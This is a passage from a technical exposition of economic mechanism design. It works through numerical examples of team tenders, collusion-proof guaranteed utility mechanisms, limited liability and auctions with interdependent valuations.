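The zero average also depends on what Csóka calls perfect informational separation, which requires each new chance event to be independent of everything the other participants already know. Suppose agents 2 and 4 are certain to be hired, and agent 4 believes that her motor works with probability 0.5, but agent 2 knows that the true probability is 0.4. He can falsely claim that her motor would save him 5 if it works and cost him an extra 5 if it fails. At her odds, this claim doesn't change the value of the project,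 but it raises both the payment for her success and the charge for her failure by 5. This in effect makes her bet 5 at even odds, and he gains 1 on average at her expense. She can limit this danger by accepting higher stakes only on better terms.

Nobody can describe a real job completely in advance, so *Efficient Teamwork* lets agents revise their trees during the work. An agent who revises his tree pays any resulting fall in the project's value or receives any rise. If agent 2 learns after the good news that finishing will cost 9 instead of 6, he pays 3 and the planner reimburses the full 9. If he finds a way to do it for 4, he receives 2 and the planner reimburses only 4. In both cases his net payoff is the same as if he had kept the change to himself, but reporting it lets the planner take it into account.

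### First-price tenders

The planner can lose money under the second-price rule. If agents 1 and 3 had not applied, agents 2 and 4 would each have been indispensable and received compensation of 2, so the planner would have paid a total of 4 for a project worth 2.

Two agents can also make themselves indispensable. Suppose agent 4 offers a motor that fits only an odd bracket, and only agent 2 offers that bracket. Agent 4 then reports costs that are 10 too low, so the team appears to be worth 12 and each member's compensation rises from 1 to 11. Agent 4 loses 10 in reimbursement but recovers it as compensation, while agent 2 gains 10 at the planner's expense. They could do the same with any larger understatement of agent 4's costs.

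The second-price rule also requires the value of the prize to be public. If the planner could claim that the machine was worth 22 instead of 20, agents 1 and 3 would appear to be worth 2.6 and agents 2 and 4 worth 3. Each winner's compensation would fall from 1 to 0.4.

The first-price form removes the compensation. Each candidate offers a contract at his own price, normally his costs plus a fixed profit. Suppose agents 2 and 4 each ask for a profit of 0.5, and agents 1 and 3 ask for none. The table shows the payments when everyone is honest.

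| | Second price, motor works | Second price, motor fails | First price, motor works | First price, motor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 receives | 8 | 2 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent 4 receives | 12 | −2 | 11.5 | −2.5 |
| The planner keeps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In August 2026, Csóka restated this mechanism, calling the planner the principal: "The principal chooses a strategy that maximizes her minimum utility." To find this strategy, the planner imagines that all the accepted agents work together against the project and can send any messages and deliver any results. The planner then chooses the offers, instructions and payments that give the highest guaranteed result.

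The payments for luck follow from this rule. An honest offer lets the planner attach any rewards and charges to an agent's chance events, as long as they average zero at the reported odds. If the planner just paid agent 4 a flat 4.5, she might report success and deliver a useless motor. The planner would then lose 12, including the 7.5 owed to agent 2. A reward of 7 for success, a charge of 7 for failure, and a further charge of 20 if she reports a working motor and it fails guarantee the planner a gain of 1 whatever agent 4 does. The rule makes the agents bear their own risks, which also makes different combinations of offers comparable. Csóka stresses that the rule doesn't assume a pessimistic planner.

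First-price tenders are less vulnerable to secret agreements. Agents 2 and 4 could bid openly as a consortium and divide the work and the money themselves. Their joint offer can reproduce any pair of offers they might secretly coordinate, so they gain nothing by keeping the agreement secret. They may still gain from forming a consortium, especially if it leaves the planner with few competing offers.

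The drawback of this protection is that the best team may lose, just as the best single contractor can. If agents 2 and 4 each ask for a profit of 0.7, the planner would keep only 0.6 by hiring them, so it hires agents 1 and 3 instead and keeps 1. The total payoff falls from 2 to 1. But if all offers consist of true costs plus a fixed profit, the choice of team is the only inefficient decision.

Agents may have reasons to distort their offers in other ways. A contractor who might get either a small or a large job, depending on the other offers, would usually want a larger profit on the large one, so his offer would not be his true cost plus a fixed amount.

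Csóka proves that the first-price form is exactly efficient in two special cases:

- Under perfect competition, the best attainable total stays the same if any one agent drops out. If the example had a second candidate just like agent 2 and another just like agent 4, anyone who asked for a profit would be replaced. Honest offers are then a quasi-dominant equilibrium, and the planner keeps the full 2.
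- The agents may know one another's trees while the planner doesn't. Agents 2 and 4 then know that they can ask for a combined profit of just under 1 without losing to agents 1 and 3. They can split this profit in many ways, but each split is an equilibrium with the right team. The planner keeps at least as much as under the second-price rule.

The second result uses a slightly weaker equilibrium concept. In both cases, the agents' actions and luck can remain hidden during the work.

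Between these extremes, there is no general guarantee of efficiency. Csóka expects the losses under reasonable competition to be much like those in an ordinary first-price auction for several items, with no further losses from poor cooperation during the work. He supports this with intuition about competition, not a general theorem. Buyers already use such auctions without a guarantee of efficiency, so his expectation is a reasonable argument for trying the mechanism. But a buyer with only two or three serious bidders can't use it to estimate the losses.

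### Paying after bad luck

The main practical objection to both forms is that an agent can lose money after an honest attempt fails. If the motor fails, agent 4 has already spent 4 on the attempt and must pay another 2 under the second-price rule, for a loss of 6. If it works, she gains 8. The two outcomes are equally likely, so her average gain is 1.

In *Efficient Teamwork*, Csóka treats risk aversion as a serious practical problem and doesn't expect exact efficiency unless agents are risk-neutral. Gains and losses largely cancel out over many independent jobs, but slowly. An agent who does 100 jobs like agent 4's gains 100 on average but still has about a 7% chance of an overall loss.

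Rare disasters are harder to average out. *Efficient Teamwork* considers a contractor who builds a section of railway for 100. The work has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a fault causes a loss of 10,000 if nobody corrects it. An inspector can check the work at a cost of 1. The inspector finds 99% of faults and corrects each for another 100. The table shows the payments before any profit.

| What happens | Contractor | Inspector |
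|---|---|---|
| The work is sound | receives 101.99 | receives 1 |
| The inspector corrects a fault | pays 97.01 | receives 200 |
| The inspector misses a fault | pays 97.01 | pays 9,800 |

Both break even on average. The inspector has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay 9,800, but a person who normally earns a small profit on a job that costs 1 may never be able to pay that much. Even a firm would need tens of thousands of inspections before such losses became predictable.

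Risk-averse agents can ask for more money when their payments vary more. Csóka allows honest offers to include such preferences, so the planner can weigh the cost of leaving a risk with an agent against the benefit of better incentives. Agent 4 needs a difference of at least 10 between her payments for success and failure to prefer the careful method, because that method costs 2 more and raises her chance of success by 0.2. The planner could reduce the difference from 14 to 10 without making her careless, but would then bear part of the risk and no longer have the same guarantee.

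If an agent can't pay anything, the planner may still be able to motivate her but not to select her correctly. A payment of 10 for success and nothing for failure gives agent 4 the same average gain of 1. But, as with the single job that may fail, it can attract less reliable candidates whom a charge for failure would keep away.

*Efficient Teamwork* proposes that agents without enough money to cover their liability find a sponsor who takes it over for a fee. A sponsor who knows the agent well can judge the risk and may also supervise the work. Csóka doesn't prove how efficient this would be.

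*Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) studies labour contracts for workers whose privately known costs are independent. Designing these contracts is trivial if payments are unrestricted, but not if there is a limit on what workers can be made to pay (limited liability).

### Debts that later success can repay

A planner who deals with the same agents for a long time can wait to collect payment until they have the money. Chassang and Kapon (2022), in *Prior-free dynamic allocation under limited liability*, study a planner who repeatedly allocates a resource such as land, water or credit. Agents pay at the end of each period, and only out of what they have just produced.

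Suppose two farmers want the same plot every season. Farmer A harvests a crop worth 20 with probability one half and nothing otherwise, while farmer B always harvests a crop worth 6. A should get the plot and make a pivot payment of 6, which is B's loss. After a failed harvest, A owes 6 but has nothing to pay with. A's harvests are worth 10 per season on average, so A can usually repay the debt later.

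Agents could abuse a rule that let them run up debts without limit. A farmer whose crop succeeds with probability 0.2 could make the same claims as A and get the plot, although the harvest is worth only 4 on average. If the planner can't see the harvest, this farmer could also deny having one and never pay.

Chassang and Kapon therefore have the planner sometimes ignore the reports of agents who have fallen behind. In every period, the planner draws a random group of agents and makes the best decision for that group, according to their reports. The more an agent owes, the more likely the planner is to leave him out. For every agent, the rule keeps the total

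$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\text{harm to the others in period }t-\text{payment in period }t\big)$$

from growing in proportion to the number of periods $T$. It keeps the output lost by excluding agents within the same kind of limit. To do this, the planner adjusts the probabilities of exclusion with a method from online optimisation, which needs no forecast of how the agents' values will develop.

Over a long horizon, decisions become almost efficient on average, and an agent can gain almost nothing by lying. Chassang and Kapon prove that honesty is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise his average payoff by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The result holds even if the planner has to rely on the agents' own reports of their output.

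A planner might want to abandon the rule if it required excluding a productive agent for good. In a modified version, the planner never excludes an agent completely. An agent who keeps missing payments has less and less influence, but the planner quickly restores it once he starts paying again. Under this version, decisions remain approximately efficient after any history, even a long series of lies.

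This helps A and B because they compete for the plot every season, but a team formed for one project has no later periods in which to repay. Chassang and Kapon also assume that past decisions don't affect what a resource will be worth to an agent later. Agent 2's casing doesn't fit this assumption, because he can finish it only if the planner had him start it.

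## Three agents who can coordinate their reports

Agents 2 and 4 in the machine project could coordinate their offers and take money from the planner. If the payments sum to zero, the planner cannot lose money, but two agents can still coordinate at the expense of a third. Csóka shows this with the three neighbours, each equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6 from a footbridge. The planner builds it if at least two report gains.

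### Two neighbours against the third

Under AGV, each neighbour who reports a loss pays 1 to each who reports a gain. Suppose the first neighbour would lose 6, the second would gain 10, and they tell each other this. If both claim a gain, the planner builds the bridge whatever the third neighbour reports.

If the third neighbour reports a loss, honest reports from the other two would stop the bridge from being built. The second would receive 2 and the first would pay 1, for a total of 1. If both claim a gain instead, they get a bridge worth 4 to them together and collect 2 from the third neighbour, for a total of 6. She ends up with −8 instead of −1.

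If she reports a gain, the planner builds the bridge whether or not the first neighbour lies. Lying saves him a payment of 2, half of which would have gone to her, so the pair's total rises from 3 to 4.

On average, the pair gains 3 and the third neighbour loses 4. Lying loses the first neighbour 1 on average and gains the second 4, so the second has to compensate the first privately. Csóka and his co-authors also give an example in which both liars gain without such a payment.

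*Collusion-Proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Liu, 2018) models collusion as a mediator who collects the agents' true types, tells them what to report and arranges side payments among them. A mechanism is collusion-proof if every such scheme that the agents are willing to follow gives each agent the same expected payoff as honest reporting. The dynamic pivot mechanism fails this test. The balanced team mechanism passes with two agents, who have no third party to exploit, but fails with three or more.

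### Settling each report with the people it affects

AGV evaluates each report as if it were the only one and splits the cost equally among the others. The Guaranteed Utility Mechanism changes both rules. Csóka, Liu and colleagues developed it for dynamic problems in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, but it also works for a single decision.

The planner processes the reports in a fixed order. Let $U_j(r_1,\dots,r_k)$ be the payoff that agent $j$ can expect from the decision once the planner has processed the first $k$ reports and treats the remaining ones as random. When the planner processes agent $i$'s report, agent $j$ pays him

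$$\gamma^{i\to j}=U_j(r_1,\dots,r_i)-U_j(r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

If this is negative, agent $i$ pays agent $j$. Every payment goes from one agent to another, so the budget balances.

Suppose the reports are −6, −6 and 10. The table shows how the expected payoffs change.

| Reports processed | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Third neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −6 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
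| −6, −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −6, −6, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first report lowers each of the other neighbours' expected payoffs by 0.5, so the first neighbour pays each of them 0.5. The second report rules out the bridge. This spares the first neighbour an expected loss of 1.5, so he pays the second 1.5. The third loses an expected gain of 2.5, so the second pays her 2.5. The third report changes nothing. The net transfers to the three neighbours are −2.5, −0.5 and 3.

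Repeating this for all eight combinations of reports gives an honest neighbour's utility, including transfers.

| Neighbour | Earlier reports | Utility if he loses from the bridge | Utility if he gains from it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | −2.5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| Second | −6 | −0.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Second | 10 | −4.5 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Third | −6, −6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | one of each | −4 | 10 | 3 |
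| Third | 10, 10 | −5 | 11 | 3 |

The table omits later reports because the payment exactly offsets any effect they have on a neighbour's payoff by changing the decision. Earlier reports affect how much his payoff depends on his own type, but not his average payoff. Before he learns his type, an honest neighbour therefore has an expected payoff of 3, whatever the others report.

The order treats the neighbours differently, but the planner can average the payments over all six orders without changing the guarantees. With the averaged payments, if two neighbours report losses, each pays 3 to the one who would have gained. If two report gains, each pays 1 to the one who loses. Under AGV, the neighbour who loses pays 2 instead.

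### Guarantees that add up to the maximum

The planner builds the bridge for two gainers with probability 3/8 and for three with probability 1/8, so the highest expected total is

$$\tfrac38\cdot14+\tfrac18\cdot30=9=3+3+3 .$$

By definition, each agent $i$ in a guaranteed utility equilibrium has a strategy that gives him an expected utility of at least $C_i$ whatever the others do, and the sum of the $C_i$ is the highest total expected utility that the agents could reach by any strategies.

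Honesty is an equilibrium, as it is with the team for the machine project, because the others' guarantees leave at most 3 for an agent who lies.

There may be other equilibria, but in each of them every neighbour expects at least 3, because he could expect that much by being honest. *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators* makes the same point about guarantees in general. Since the total can't exceed 9, everyone expects exactly 3 and the decision is efficient. This rules out inefficient equilibria like the one in the Vickrey auction with two bidders.

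Finally, two neighbours who coordinate can't expect more than 6 together, because an honest third neighbour still expects 3. The table compares three payment rules for the pair from the AGV example, whose true types are −6 and 10.

| Payment rule | Third reports a loss: pair honest | Third reports a loss: both claim a gain | Third reports a gain: pair honest | Third reports a gain: both claim a gain |
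|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGV | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Pivot | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Guaranteed utility, averaged over orders | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Without a balanced budget, guaranteeing honest neighbours an average payoff would not stop them from profiting by coordinating their reports. Csóka constructs a Groves rule for the bridge that makes honesty a dominant strategy and gives each honest neighbour an average of 3. But if all three neighbours share their information, they can report three losses whenever the bridge is inefficient and three gains whenever it is efficient. The decisions stay the same, but the planner pays each neighbour 3 or 1 every time, and their expected total rises from 9 to 15.

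Honesty is not a dominant strategy under the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism. If the first neighbour would lose from the bridge but knew that both others would report losses, he could claim a gain and end up with 8.5 instead of −2.5. *Guaranteed Payoff Equilibrium* treats the lack of a dominant strategy as an advantage for mechanism design, because guarantees are possible in problems where no efficient mechanism makes honesty dominant. For example, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a guaranteed utility equilibrium. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads or tails at random can't lose on average, although neither player has a dominant strategy.

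### Many periods and hidden actions

With many periods, $U_j$ becomes the forecast of agent $j$'s payoff over the whole process. The planner updates it after every report, assuming that all reports are true and that everyone follows the recommended actions. Csóka gives an example in which Blue's news raises Red's expected payoff by 15 and lowers Green's by 5. The balanced team mechanism would pay Blue 10 and split the cost equally among the other agents. In this mechanism, Red pays Blue 15 and Blue pays Green 5.

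The proof follows an honest agent's forecast payoff plus the transfers he has received so far. This sum can change in two ways:

- When he reports his own news, his forecast may rise or fall, and so may the others' forecasts, which determine what they pay him. Both changes average zero, as under the balanced team mechanism.
- When someone else reports, the payment cancels the change in his forecast, whether or not the report is true.

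The sum therefore stays the same on average from the first period to the last, when it equals his utility. The other agents' hidden actions don't matter, because they can affect him only through reports and public decisions. Since the efficient policy maximises the expected total, the guarantees again add up to that maximum.

In the two-period sale, only one party has news at a time and there is no third party to share the cost, so these payments are the same as those of the balanced team mechanism. With more agents, the difference can be large. In another of Csóka's examples, Blue and Red will each turn out to value a project at 4 or 1, and it would cost Green 6. The project is efficient only if both values are 4. Over several periods, Blue and Red report the current probabilities $b_t$ and $r_t$ that their own values will be 4. Under the balanced team mechanism, Blue's incentive payment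 is

$$2\,r_{t-1}\,(b_{t-1}-b_t).$$

Blue in effect buys and sells probability at a price of $2r_{t-1}$, which depends on Red's last report. Red's payment has the same form. If both alternate between reporting 0 and 1, they buy when the price is 0 and sell when it is 2. Each receives an incentive payment of 2 every second period, mostly at the expense of agents who have no stake in the project. The Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, averaged over orders, bases the price on the average of Red's last two reports, so their alternating reports keep the price at 1 and earn them nothing.

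Liu proved a partial converse. Suppose the agents are patient, the influence of their starting types fades over time, and they could improve on the planner's decision rule for themselves by coordinating their reports. Then no balanced mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium can be collusion-proof. A planner who wants an outcome other than the one that maximizes the agents' total payoff therefore has to expect collusion in a long relationship.

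### Eliminating strategies that can only do worse

Csóka and colleagues also criticise the older mechanisms for reasons unrelated to secret agreements. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. Iterated elimination removes such strategies, then removes any that are weakly dominated in the smaller game that remains, and repeats this until no weakly dominated strategies are left.

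An example under AGV shows how this can lead agents to stop reporting honestly. A planner chooses between no investment, a small one and a big one. Agents 1 and 2 each have a low or a high type with equal probability, and agent 3 bears the cost.

| Decision | Agent 1, low or high | Agent 2, low or high | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 | 0 |
| Small | 10 or 20 | 0 or 0 | −10 |
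| Big | 20 or 32 | 5 or 10 | −30 |

The planner makes no investment if agent 1 reports low. If agent 1 reports high, the planner makes a small investment when agent 2 reports low and a big one when agent 2 reports high. This policy is efficient, although in some cases another decision would be equally efficient. Under AGV, reporting high instead of low costs agent 1 a transfer of 15 and agent 2 a transfer of 4.

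1. If agent 1's type is high, reporting high brings at least 20 for a charge of 15, so he always does so.
2. Agent 2 now knows that agent 1 reports high at least half the time. If agent 2's type is high, reporting high brings at least 5 on average for a charge of 4, so she does so too.
3. If agent 1's type is low, reporting high brings 10 or 20, depending on agent 2's report. Agent 2 reports high at least half the time, so this averages at least 15, which covers the charge. Honesty is never better for him and is worse if agent 2 sometimes exaggerates, so elimination removes it.
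4. Agent 1 now always reports high. If agent 2's type is low, reporting high brings her 5 for a charge of 4, so she also always reports high.

The planner then always makes the big investment, even when both types are low and it loses 5 in total.

The third step depends on agent 1 being exactly indifferent when agent 2 is honest. Csóka proves that honesty survives elimination under AGV if the efficient decision is always unique. But he doesn't find this very reassuring, since breaking the indifference by a tiny amount gives agent 1 only a tiny reason to be honest. Under the balanced team mechanism, elimination can remove every efficient combination of strategies even when the efficient policy is unique.

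Csóka and his three co-authors prove that, for the dynamic pivot mechanism, there is a setting in which iterated elimination removes every efficient combination of strategies, including honesty by everyone, regardless of the order in which strategies are eliminated. Efficiency in that setting requires agents to trust one another to be honest, as well as to avoid strategies that can only do worse.

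The proposition doesn't contradict Bergemann and Välimäki, because honesty is still a periodic ex post equilibrium in that setting. It also doesn't imply that elimination removes honesty in every problem. In a single decision, honesty is a dominant strategy under the pivot rule, so elimination can't remove it unless an equivalent strategy remains. The proposition is also not a prediction of how people behave, because few people would reason through a long chain of eliminations and expect everyone else to do the same.

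The Guaranteed Utility Mechanism remains efficient after elimination. If elimination removes an honest strategy, it leaves another that does at least as well against all the remaining strategies. That strategy therefore has the same guarantee, and the guarantees still add up to the maximum.

### What the exact result requires

As under the balanced team mechanism, the planner must know the right probabilities at the start. In a dynamic problem, this means the agents' starting types are fixed and known. If the first neighbour's true chance of gaining from the bridge is 0.4 instead of 0.5, he gets only $0.6\times(-2.5)+0.4\times8.5=1.9$ on average from reporting honestly.

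The agents must also be risk-neutral, because the guarantee of 3 is an average. A neighbour who dislikes risk would value an even chance of −2.5 or 8.5 at less than 3. Averaging over orders reduces this risk somewhat. According to Csóka, it gives the smallest sum of the variances of the agents' utilities among all rules that give an efficient guaranteed utility equilibrium.

The most delicate requirement, as in the machine project, is perfect informational separation, which means that nobody may know anything about another agent's news in advance. Suppose the first neighbour finds out the others' types before he reports. He can claim a gain when all three would lose, which brings him 11 more than an honest report would, and claim a loss when all three would gain, which brings him 5 more. The decisions are still right, but he now expects 5, and the other two together expect 4 instead of 6.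 If he has only a 1% chance of finding out, he gains 0.02 on average, but the guarantees still no longer add up to exactly 9, so the proof fails.

Processing his report last would solve this problem, because he would then learn nothing from the others' types that their honest reports had not already revealed. In practice, the planner can process reports in the order they arrive. Each agent then only needs to be able to report his news before anyone else learns anything about it. Unlike the balanced team mechanism, this one still works if agents learn one another's earlier types.

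### Agents who know their own prospects better than the planner

A planner who doesn't know the agents' starting types can ask for them, but can then guarantee less. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka 2025, revised July 2026) illustrates this with a single good and three agents. Each agent knows the distribution of his own value before he learns the value itself, but the planner doesn't know these distributions.

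| Agent | Value of the good | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anything from 2 to 14, equally likely | 3.67 |
| 2 | anything from 5 to 11, equally likely | 3.17 |
| 3 | exactly 8 | 2.67 |

Each agent's guarantee is what he could expect if the other two had his distribution and the good went to whoever valued it most, so it depends only on his own distribution. The three guarantees add up to 9.5, while giving the good to the agent with the highest value is worth 9.94 on average.

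The planner first asks for the distributions and then runs the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism as if the answers were true, with fixed transfers that raise everyone to at least his guarantee. An honest agent still gets his guarantee if the others lie about their distributions. This works whenever the guarantees are affordable for every possible combination of starting types, and Csóka proves that they are.

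Reporting the distributions honestly need not be an equilibrium, because an agent may be able to get more of the remaining 0.44 by lying. But no agent accepts less than his guarantee in equilibrium, so the total in every equilibrium, averaged over the distributions the agents might have, is at least the sum of the guarantees.

To find out how good these guarantees are, Csóka considers a good that a planner allocates repeatedly, with each agent $i$ entitled to a share $\alpha_i$ of the rounds. Let $R$ be the rank of an agent's value $V$ within his own distribution $D$, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The guarantee per round is

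$$f^*(\alpha,D)=E\big[V\,R^{\,1/\alpha-1}\big].$$

The planner can provide this by giving the good to the agent with the highest $R_i^{1/\alpha_i}$. On average, each agent then wins exactly his share of the rounds. With three equal shares, an agent whose value is the median of his own distribution wins with probability $(1/2)^2=1/4$.

Csóka proves that no rule that respects these shares can give every agent more than 1.147 times his guarantee, so the guarantees are at least $1/1.147\approx0.872$ of the best that such a rule could offer everyone in proportion to these guarantees. This factor does not mean that the mechanism achieves 87.2% of the highest possible total payoff. If the comparison also includes rules that ignore the shares, the limit rises to 1.283 and the factor falls to 0.779.

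A first-price tender, like Csóka's for the machine project, is another way for the planner to learn the starting types.

### Keeping accounts without money

Some groups, such as researchers who share a telescope, can't use money. If the same decision comes up many times, the planner can instead keep a running balance between each pair of agents and record the payments that the mechanism would have required. An agent whose balance with any other agent falls below a limit loses his say in all later rounds.

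An honest agent's entries average zero, so over $T$ rounds his balance usually drifts by order $\sqrt T$. Csóka sets the limits at order $\sqrt T\ln T$, which an honest agent is unlikely to reach but a persistent liar will. The honest agent loses a little because he might reach a limit by bad luck, and because the others never pay what they still owe him when the rounds end.

For agent 1 in the example, the guaranteed total over $T$ rounds is

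$$3.67\,T-10.26\,\sqrt T\,\ln T-13.25 .$$

This is negative, and therefore useless, for 100 rounds. It is about 2.72 per round for 10,000 rounds and 3.52 for a million. Csóka conjectures that better accounts could reduce the loss to order $\ln T$, which would make the method practical for much shorter relationships.

Without money, the planner also has no common unit for comparing the agents' values. In the example, the planner multiplies agent 1's reported value by 0.84 and agent 2's by 0.96, then gives the good to the agent with the highest weighted value. These weights act as exchange rates and determine how the agents divide any surplus above their guarantees.

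## Agents whose information affects what others want

The payment rules for the shared machine, the electricity market and the two-period sale all rely on agents having private values, but bidders for an oil field often don't have them. When one agent's information affects what a decision is worth to the others, economists call the agents' values interdependent.

*Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations* (Liu, 2018) gives an example in which a government sells drilling licences for two neighbouring areas, one after the other, to firm A or firm B. An area with $s$ units of oil is worth $2s-1$ to A and $3s-6$ to B.

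| Oil in the area | Worth to A | Worth to B | Efficient winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | A |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | B |

Only A knows how much oil the first area holds, and only B knows how much the second holds. Each area is equally likely to hold either of two amounts, and the two areas hold the same amount with probability 3/4.

### Why the Groves payment fails

With interdependent values, the Groves payment without its constant term becomes

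$$t_i(r)=\sum_{j\neq i}u_j\big(x^*(r),r\big).$$

Agent $i$'s report now enters twice, through the decision and through the others' payoffs. Under private values it entered only through the decision.

The table shows what A ends up with in the first auction. The last column uses B's actual payoff instead of the one calculated from A's report.

| Oil | A reports | Groves payment from reports | Pivot payment from reports | Payment of B's real payoff |
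|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 11 |

Under the Groves payment, A claims 6 units when there are only 4. B then gets the licence, and the government pays A 12, although the licence is worth only 6 to B. Under the pivot payment, A claims 4 units when there are 6. A then pays only 6 for a licence that is worth 12 to B.

No other payment based on A's report alone would work. Suppose A receives $b$ more for reporting 6 than for reporting 4. If there are 4 units, A is honest only if $b\le7$. If there are 6, an honest report means giving up a licence worth 11, so A is honest only if $b\ge11$.

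The conflict arises because an extra unit of oil is worth 2 to A but 3 to B, so more oil makes A want the licence more but also makes B the efficient winner. The second auction has no such conflict because B is the informed firm and should win when there is more oil. If B pays 11 for the licence when it reports 6 units, it gains 1 by reporting truthfully when there are 6 and would lose 5 by reporting 6 when there are 4.

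A single-crossing condition requires an agent's information to affect his own value more strongly than anyone else's. *Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) generalised the Vickrey auction to interdependent values when a single number can represent each buyer's information. It also showed that no auction is generally efficient when the information has several dimensions.

### Two pieces of information

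An example adapted from Mezzetti (2003), *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, shows what goes wrong when an agent's private information has a second dimension. Firm 1 knows both the quantity of oil in a tract, $q$, and its own fixed cost of extraction, $c$. The tract is worth $2q-c$ to firm 1 and $q$ to firm 2, so firm 1 should get it if $q>c$.

If $q=18$ and $c=19$, the tract is worth 17 to firm 1 and 18 to firm 2. If $q=12$ and $c=11$, it is worth 13 to firm 1 and 12 to firm 2. Firm 1 should give up the tract in the first case and keep it in the second. But any payment large enough to make firm 1 give up the tract when it is worth 17 would also make it do so when the tract is worth 13. So no payment leads to the right allocation in both cases, even though an extra unit of oil is worth more to firm 1 than to firm 2.

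*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) explains such failures by separating what an agent cares about from what the planner needs to know. Firm 1's choices depend only on $2q-c$, but for a given value of $2q-c$, $q$ still matters to firm 2 and therefore to the efficient decision. The paper proves that no efficient mechanism can make honesty optimal if an agent has information of this kind.

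Their main theorem covers agents who have a separate signal for each alternative, when each signal affects everyone's payoff from that alternative. In the proof, the slope of an honest agent's expected utility with respect to each of his signals is proportional to the probability that the planner chooses the corresponding alternative. The change in expected utility between two sets of signals must be the same along every path between them, which restricts how these probabilities can vary with the signals. The probabilities required by efficiency satisfy this restriction only for special parameter values, such as those that give private values or complete symmetry.

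The result is strong because it rules out even mechanisms in which honesty is best only on average, and it holds even when participation need not be voluntary and the budget need not balance. But it depends on two assumptions: the agents' signals are independent, and payments depend only on reports of those signals. Relaxing either assumption may offer a way around the result.

### Waiting for the results

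Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, uses the fact that agents eventually learn what a decision was worth to them. Agents first report their types, and the planner takes the decision that would be efficient if the reports were true. The agents then observe their payoffs and report those too. Finally, the planner pays each agent the sum of the others' reported payoffs, as in the team mechanism. If the others are honest, agent $i$'s utility is the true total payoff, so he wants the planner to have the right information. The last column of the table above shows this for A. The method also works with several signals, and with payoffs that include some luck, as long as they are right on average. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium, but not a dominant strategy.

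To avoid a deficit, Mezzetti charges each agent the most that the others could have received under any decision and any type he might have had. The planner can't use the agent's actual type, because the charge would then depend on his report. In the first auction, A would always pay 12, giving it a payoff of −5 if there are 4 units of oil. A firm facing that loss would stay out if it could do so for free, so ensuring participation requires further conditions.

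The second stage also gives agents no positive reason to be honest. B's payment cannot depend on the payoff it reports, or B would misstate it. Liu objects that agents would leave at this stage if reporting cost them anything. Agents must also observe their payoffs before the planner settles the payments, and for an oil field that could take years. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) extends the two-stage idea to types that change over time, independently across agents. Its mechanism makes agents strictly prefer honesty.

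### Later reports as evidence

Liu does not need anyone to report a payoff. If B wins the first area, A's compensation depends on what B later reports about the second. Suppose A then receives 3 if B reports 4 units and 15 if B reports 6. Since neighbouring areas tend to be alike, A's expected bonus depends on what the first area really holds:

$$\tfrac34\cdot3+\tfrac14\cdot15=6\quad\text{with 4 units},\qquad \tfrac14\cdot3+\tfrac34\cdot15=12\quad\text{with 6 units}.$$

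These are B's true payoffs from the first area, so A has the same incentives as under Mezzetti's rule. A's lie can't change the odds of B's report. B has no reason to distort that report, because A's bonus comes from the government and B still faces the price of 11. (Liu's own bonuses are 4.5 and 14.5, which leave A indifferent between honesty and lying when there are 4 units.)

In general, let $\tau_i$ be the transfer that agent $i$ receives next period for today's decision $a$. It depends on the others' reports today, $\theta_{-i}$, and next period, $\theta'_{-i}$. The planner chooses it so that, for every type $\theta_i$ the agent might have,

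$$\delta\sum_{\theta'_{-i}}\tau_i(\theta'_{-i};a,\theta_{-i})\,\mu(\theta'_{-i}\mid a,\theta_i,\theta_{-i})=\sum_{j\neq i}u_j(a,\theta),$$

where $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the others' next signals. This is a system of linear equations, with one equation for each type of agent $i$ and one unknown for each combination of signals the others might report. If $P$ is the table of probabilities, with a row for each type, and $U$ lists the others' payoffs, then $\tau_i=\frac1\delta P^{-1}U$ when $P$ is square.

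A solution exists for any payoffs if no row of $P$ is a weighted sum of the other rows. Liu calls this the spanning condition. It requires the other agents to have at least as many possible signals next period as agent $i$ has types today, and when they do, almost every $P$ satisfies it. A weaker condition, convex independence, requires only that no row is a weighted average of the other rows. Under this weaker condition, the transfer must also depend on agent $i$'s own report, and the planner designs it so that a false report never raises its expected value.

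Suppose the first area could also hold 5 units, and B were then equally likely to report 4 or 6. These probabilities are the average of the other two rows, so both conditions fail. The bonuses of 3 and 15 would average 9, which equals B's payoff from 5 units. But if that payoff were 10, no bonuses could match B's payoffs of 6, 10 and 12 while keeping A honest.

The proof resembles the one for the team mechanism. Today's transfers are payments for yesterday's decision, so agent $i$'s report today doesn't affect his own transfer today. His report affects him only through today's decision, including the transfer he will receive next period for that decision. On average, that transfer equals the others' true payoffs, so he wants the decision that maximises everyone's total payoff. Honesty is therefore a periodic ex post equilibrium. This depends on the others being honest next period, because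 the mechanism uses their reports to estimate their payoffs.

Evidence from the same period would be easier to manipulate. In a variation of the example, the firms' signals about the first area may be positively or negatively correlated, and only A knows which. The government could ask A about the correlation and then make the licence price depend on B's report. Liu shows that A could gain 4 whenever there are 6 units of oil by misstating the correlation and then reversing its report about the oil.

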